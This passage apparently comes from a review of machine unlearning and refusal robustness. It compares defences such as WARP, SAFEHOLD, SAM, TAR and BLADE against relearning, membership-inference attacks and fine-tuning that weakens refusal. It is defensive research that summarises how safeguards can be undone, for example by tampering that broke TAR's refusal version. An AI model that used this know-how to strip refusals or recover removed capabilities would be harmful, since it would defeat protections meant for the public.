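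Unlearned models that have moved far from their original weights tend to resist relearning better. A network's weights can also move without affecting its outputs, and Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, use such moves to protect the privacy of forgotten data. In the two-weight model, (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) both give ab = 1, but the gradient of the output has length about 4.0 at the first pair and 1.4 at the second. WARP looks for moves of this kind that make the gradients on the forget set smaller and take the weights further from the original ones:

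minimise Σ‖forget gradient‖² − β‖new weights − original weights‖²

In its main version, WARP keeps outputs on the retain set nearly constant by changing weights only along directions that the retain data barely uses. AlphaEdit protects old facts in the same way, so unlearning and model editing share this technique, but neither result shows that a repair for one method works for another.

Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six unlearning methods for image classifiers. They then tested whether an attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning could tell forgotten pictures from ones the model had never seen. The best result was with a method called PGU, where the attack's score fell from 0.659 to 0.533. Random guessing would score 0.5, so WARP removed 79% of the attacker's advantage, although the paper reports 92%. In the main tests, accuracy on new pictures changed by at most about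 one percentage point.

These attacks are meant to reveal what data a model was trained on, whereas relearning is meant to restore what it could do. Maheri and colleagues leave relearning to future work, and moving the weights may not be enough to prevent it. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections can move the weights a long way, but the network is otherwise identical and relearns in the same way. In ordinary unlearning, the distance the weights move may predict resistance to relearning only because large moves usually change what the network computes.

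### Protecting refusal during later training

SAFEHOLD, a defence for code models from November 2026, protects refusals during later training. Defences at this stage suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It could, for example, add harmful requests with refusals to the customer's data, or remove the part of each training step that weakens refusal. Either way, refusal becomes something to retain, and the company again has to balance retaining it against learning the customer's task. This is hard with code models because harmless programming requests share so many words with harmful ones.

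The same approach could in principle preserve model edits if the company put the new facts in the retain set. It suits unlearning less well, because the company would have to keep examples of the data the model was supposed to forget. It also gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can train without the safeguard.

### The repairs compared

None of these experiments tests a repair on model editing, where the model must still give the new answer after later training. A developer could simulate ordinary fine-tuning while choosing an edit's new value, so that the edit still works after fine-tuning shifts the subject's key.

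| Repair | Where tested | Gain | Cost | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Unlearning, Llama 3.1 | Almost none with NPO; with CIR, accuracy after retraining fell from 37.2% to 28.5% on cybersecurity but rose in biology | About half as much computing again per step | None; tested only on unlearning |
| MCU | Unlearning, three language models | After equal forgetting, accuracy after retraining was 6.3 points lower on cybersecurity and 4.2 in biology | 1.5 to 2.2 times as many steps | None; tested only on unlearning |
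| TAR | Unlearning and refusal, Llama 3 | Biology reached 36% after the best attack, compared with 57% to 71% for other methods | Simulated attacks throughout training; severe loss of fluency | Tested on two methods, but tampering broke the refusal version |
| ResAlign | Concept erasure, Stable Diffusion | Nudity rose by at most 2 points after harmless fine-tuning | Simulated fine-tuning during erasure | Similar idea to TAR, but a separate method |
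| BLADE | Unlearning, Llama 2 and 3.2 | None against relearning; its score fell by 69%, compared with 61% for PDU | 1.1 to 6.4 times PDU's training time | None; tested only on unlearning |
| Maximising relearning delay | Unlearning in image classifiers; concept erasure | Long delays in classifiers; delays 4% to 5% shorter in Stable Diffusion | Random weights can reduce accuracy | Tested on two methods, and the gain reversed |
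| WARP | Unlearning in image classifiers | Better privacy; relearning untested | Up to about one point of accuracy | Worked with six unlearning methods, but only for privacy |
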